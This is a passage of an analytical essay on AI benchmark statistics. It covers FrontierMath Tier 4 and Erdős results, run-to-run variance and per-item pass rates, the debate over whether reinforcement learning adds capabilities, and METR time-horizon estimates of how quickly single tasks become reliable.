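Epoch AI also picked ten problems that no model had solved and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each, all of which failed. For each problem, the 132 failures in total are good evidence that the pass rate is below about 2.3%, but not that it is zero. Epoch AI gives the example of a ten-step problem where a model gets each step right half the time. The pass rate would be about 0.1%, and the model would need 709 attempts for an even chance of solving the problem once. If reliability per step rose to 80%, the pass rate would be 11%, and at 95% it would be 60%.

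Some of the ten problems may have been faulty. In October 2025 Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the benchmark's problems and allowed for an error rate of 10%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the benchmark. Correcting a wrong answer key can make an item seem newly solvable. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records such a case from January 2026, when Epoch AI repaired the grader for one problem and five model configurations received credit for answers the grader had marked wrong.

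Tier 4 results vary between runs as well. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports two runs of GPT-5 Pro, one in the web app and one in Epoch AI's own test software. Each run solved six problems, and together they solved eight, so they had only four in common.

GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of the 48 private problems in one run, according to *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. These included four new ones and 11 of the 13 that any model had solved before. The two it missed may be problems on which performance declined, but results this variable would produce a few misses anyway. *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that Epoch AI later ran GPT-5.4 ten more times, and one of those runs solved a problem that no model had solved before. GPT-5.4 Pro solved another new one, apparently with the help of a 2011 preprint it found, which let it skip much of the intended work. A model might find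 such a document on one attempt but not on another.

By September 2026, models had solved nearly all of Tier 4. OpenAI claims a score of 98% in *GPT-6 Astra*, its announcement of the model, which leaves one failure among the 41 private problems in the corrected set. In January, 31 of the original 48 had never been solved by any model. Epoch AI later removed seven Tier 4 problems and corrected 12. Even if all 19 came from those 31, at least 12 unchanged problems were unsolved in January, and Astra must have solved at least 11 of them in under eight months. OpenAI funded the benchmark and had access to the solutions to 28 of the original 48 problems, although Epoch AI found no sign that GPT-5.2 Pro had benefited from this.

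### Does reinforcement learning make new items solvable?

Epoch AI proposed that such gains show greater reliability when they come from problems that some earlier run had solved, and suggest a new capability when no earlier run had solved them. Researchers have also argued over whether reinforcement learning, which developers of reasoning models rely on heavily, makes models more reliable or gives them new capabilities.

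Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) started the dispute with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models solved more when both were given many attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training mainly makes a model more likely to produce solutions that the base model could already produce.

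The crossing of the two curves shows that training reduced the pass rate on some items. For any number of attempts k, an item's pass@k rises with its pass rate. If training had raised every item's pass rate or left it unchanged, the trained model's average would be at least as high at every k, but it is lower at large k.

Suppose training raises the pass rate on one item from 30% to 80% and lowers it on another from 2% to 0.1%. Average success on a single attempt rises from 16% to 40%. With 256 attempts, the model almost certainly solves the first item both before and after training, but its chance of solving the second falls from 99% to 23%, so the average falls from nearly 100% to 61%. An evaluator who took one answer per item would see the clear improvement on the first item but probably miss the decline on the second.

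*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that base models given many attempts often reach the right final answer by faulty reasoning. When it counted only attempts in which both the reasoning and the answer were correct, the trained model did better than the base model even at large k. The objection is reasonable for mathematics problems with short numerical answers, but another language model judged the reasoning, so the result depends on how well that model detects mistakes. The objection also applies less to programming, where a program rarely passes a good set of tests by luck.

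In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) responded by training a model with 1.5 billion parameters for many more steps than usual, on a wider range of tasks. The trained model succeeded on some tasks where the base model had failed every attempt. Gains were largest where the base model had been weak. This suggests that Yue and colleagues' result depends partly on how long the training lasts and which tasks it covers.

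Failing every attempt before training doesn't prove that an item's pass rate was exactly zero, since it could have been very small. For someone who uses the model, though, an item that goes from one success in a million attempts to one in two is newly solvable in practice. It is more useful to measure how much each item's pass rate rose or fell. Averages of pass@k don't show these individual changes, and a count of newly solved items omits the losses.

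### Open problems and the budget for one attempt

Epoch AI's newest benchmark has unusually detailed records of repeated attempts. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces 68 conjectures that Paul Erdős posed or popularised and that were still open in August 2026. To solve one, a model has to prove or disprove it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Five models made one attempt at each, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

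Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and varying the setup. Across all attempts, Astra solved five of the 68. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) lists the cost of every solution, so readers can count how many would have met the $300 limit.

| Problem | Solved at any cost | 95% interval | Cost of each solution | Solved for $300 or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
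| 74 | 6 of 6 | 54% to 100% | $47, $84, $150, $183, $218, $271 | 6 of 6 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | 40% to 100% | $154, $194, $247, $249 | 4 of 4 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | 7% to 93% | $405, $1,384 | 0 of 4 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | 1% to 91% | $363 | 0 of 3 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | 1% to 91% | $617 | 0 of 3 |

With the $300 limit, Astra solved two of these five items in every attempt and the other three in none, so success looks all-or-nothing. Without the limit, it solved each of those three in some attempts. The limit also affected the benchmark score. Astra disproved problem 1 during the main run, but the software had calculated the cost using GPT-5.6 Sol's lower prices. At the correct prices, the solution cost $405, so Epoch AI didn't count it.

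The costs of solving problem 74 give a rough item curve, with money on the horizontal axis. A budget of $50 would have covered one of the six solutions, $100 two, $200 four and $300 all six. The same model goes from mostly failing this problem to always solving it as the budget rises about sixfold. The curve is approximate because Astra could see its remaining budget and might have worked differently with a smaller one.

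On a first inspection, Adamczewski and Bloom found three distinct arguments among the six disproofs of problem 74 and three among the four proofs of problem 126, but the two disproofs of problem 1 were essentially the same. The model may have solved problems 74 and 126 so consistently because several workable routes gave it more chances to succeed, though five problems are too few to test this.

Astra failed all 172 completed attempts on 56 other conjectures, with two to five attempts at each. These failures suggest an average pass rate below about 2% on this group. They are weak evidence about any one conjecture, since three failures in a row are compatible with a pass rate as high as 63%. But Astra succeeded in all ten attempts on problems 74 and 126, and that difference is far too large to be chance, so the pass rates must differ greatly between conjectures.

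Comparisons between models are even weaker. GPT-5.6 Sol failed problem 74 once, which rules out only a pass rate above 95%. If two equally able models each solve a problem half the time, the earlier one will succeed and the later one will fail in a quarter of cases. That result is therefore weaker evidence than Epoch AI implies when it suggests that the later model is presumably worse at mathematics.

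Requiring a proof in Lean also changes what the item measures, because a model can find a correct argument and still run out of money while translating it. When an OpenAI model settled another famous Erdős problem, its written proof took 18 pages, but a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines because Lean's library lacked a result that the proof relied on. A model's success could therefore rise abruptly when someone adds a missing theorem to the library.

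New solutions will soon make these items harder to use. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October 2026, including solutions from outside Epoch AI, such as those in OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. Models trained on these proofs may reproduce them, so a later rise in success on those 17 could come from memory. Epoch AI plans to exclude problems solved before a model's training data ends. This protects the comparison between models, but it means that items on which success has started to change will no longer be tracked in newer models.

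### How long would one task take to become reliable?

Without a scale axis, one can still estimate how many months an item's transition takes. METR, whose tasks come with the time a person needs for them, fits a curve that can be used for this. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the human working time of tasks that the model completes half the time. Models typically attempt each task eight times, and METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula, which in doublings of task length is

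p = 1 / (1 + exp(-β log2(h/t))).

Here t is the time a person takes, h is the model's 50% horizon and β is the slope. Each doubling of h, or halving of t, raises the log-odds of success by β.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model's horizons on the task suite METR used at the time as 289 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, so

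ln 4 = β log2(289/27), or 1.386 = β × 3.42, which gives β = 0.41.

If the slope stays the same as models improve, raising the success rate on one task from 20% to 80% takes 6.8 doublings of the horizon. The log-odds must rise from -1.386 to +1.386, a gain of 2.77, and 2.77/0.405 = 6.8. AISI calculates that METR's results for software tasks since late 2024 imply a doubling time of about four months, so the transition would take about 27 months. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found a doubling time of seven months for the years since 2019, and at that rate the transition would take 48 months.

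A model with a 50% horizon of 27 minutes would succeed 20% of the time on a task that takes a person 289 minutes, and a model with a 50% horizon of 52 hours would succeed 80% of the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that METR's measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, so METR can't yet check the prediction for a 52-hour horizon.

The slope is also uncertain. *How to game the METR plot* gives a 95% interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon. If the 80% horizon stayed at 27 minutes, those limits would imply transitions of 16 and 44 months. Opus 4.5's curve is also flatter than usual. *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49* explains that this is because the model did particularly well on longer tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) puts the average slope on the original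 suite at roughly 0.6, which implies a transition of 18 months.

Models should go from failing to succeeding at a typical single task in less time than any of these figures imply, because METR fits one curve to many tasks, and the time a task takes people is an imperfect measure of how hard it is for a model. AISI notes that models struggle with some tasks that people finish quickly, but easily complete others that people find hard. The fitted curve, like a benchmark average, can therefore be shallow even if models switch abruptly from failure to success on each task.

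The theory section's formula for combining the two spreads gives a rough correction. The table uses a normal curve instead of the logistic one and assumes a four-month doubling time. The first column is the standard deviation of difficulty among tasks that take humans the same amount of time, as a multiple of task length.

| Spread in difficulty among tasks of equal length | Time for one task to go from 20% to 80% |
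|---|---|
| None | 27 months |
| 4-fold | 24 months |
| 8-fold | 18 months |
| 16-fold | 5 months |

If the spread between tasks were about 17-fold, it would account for the whole slope of the fitted curve, and every task could switch instantly from failure to success. METR's eight attempts per task could help to estimate the spread. If every task of a certain length had a pass rate of 50%, only about one in 128 would have eight successes or eight failures. A much larger share would mean that tasks of equal length differ widely in difficulty for the model. The correction applies to the typical task, and some tasks may have curves flatter than the pooled one.

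ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* offers a hint that models can go quickly from failing some tasks to solving them. The tasks are interactive puzzles in which a player has to work out the rules by trying things. ARC Prize found that once a frontier model understands the rules, it generally performs about as efficiently as a person. It had expected models to need many more actions than people even when they succeeded. This finding covers only the number of actions in solved puzzles, so a model's chance of understanding the rules could still rise gradually from version to version.

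The Tier 4 results are hard to reconcile with a 27-month transition. Two doublings of the time horizon in eight months would, at Opus 4.5's slope, raise a pass rate of 5% to only 11%, yet Astra solved at least 11 unchanged problems that no model had solved in January. Either horizons in mathematics grew much faster than METR's software trend, or these problems have much steeper curves than METR's pooled one. Running the January models many more times on the same problems would help distinguish these explanations by showing whether their pass rates were already a few per cent or far lower.
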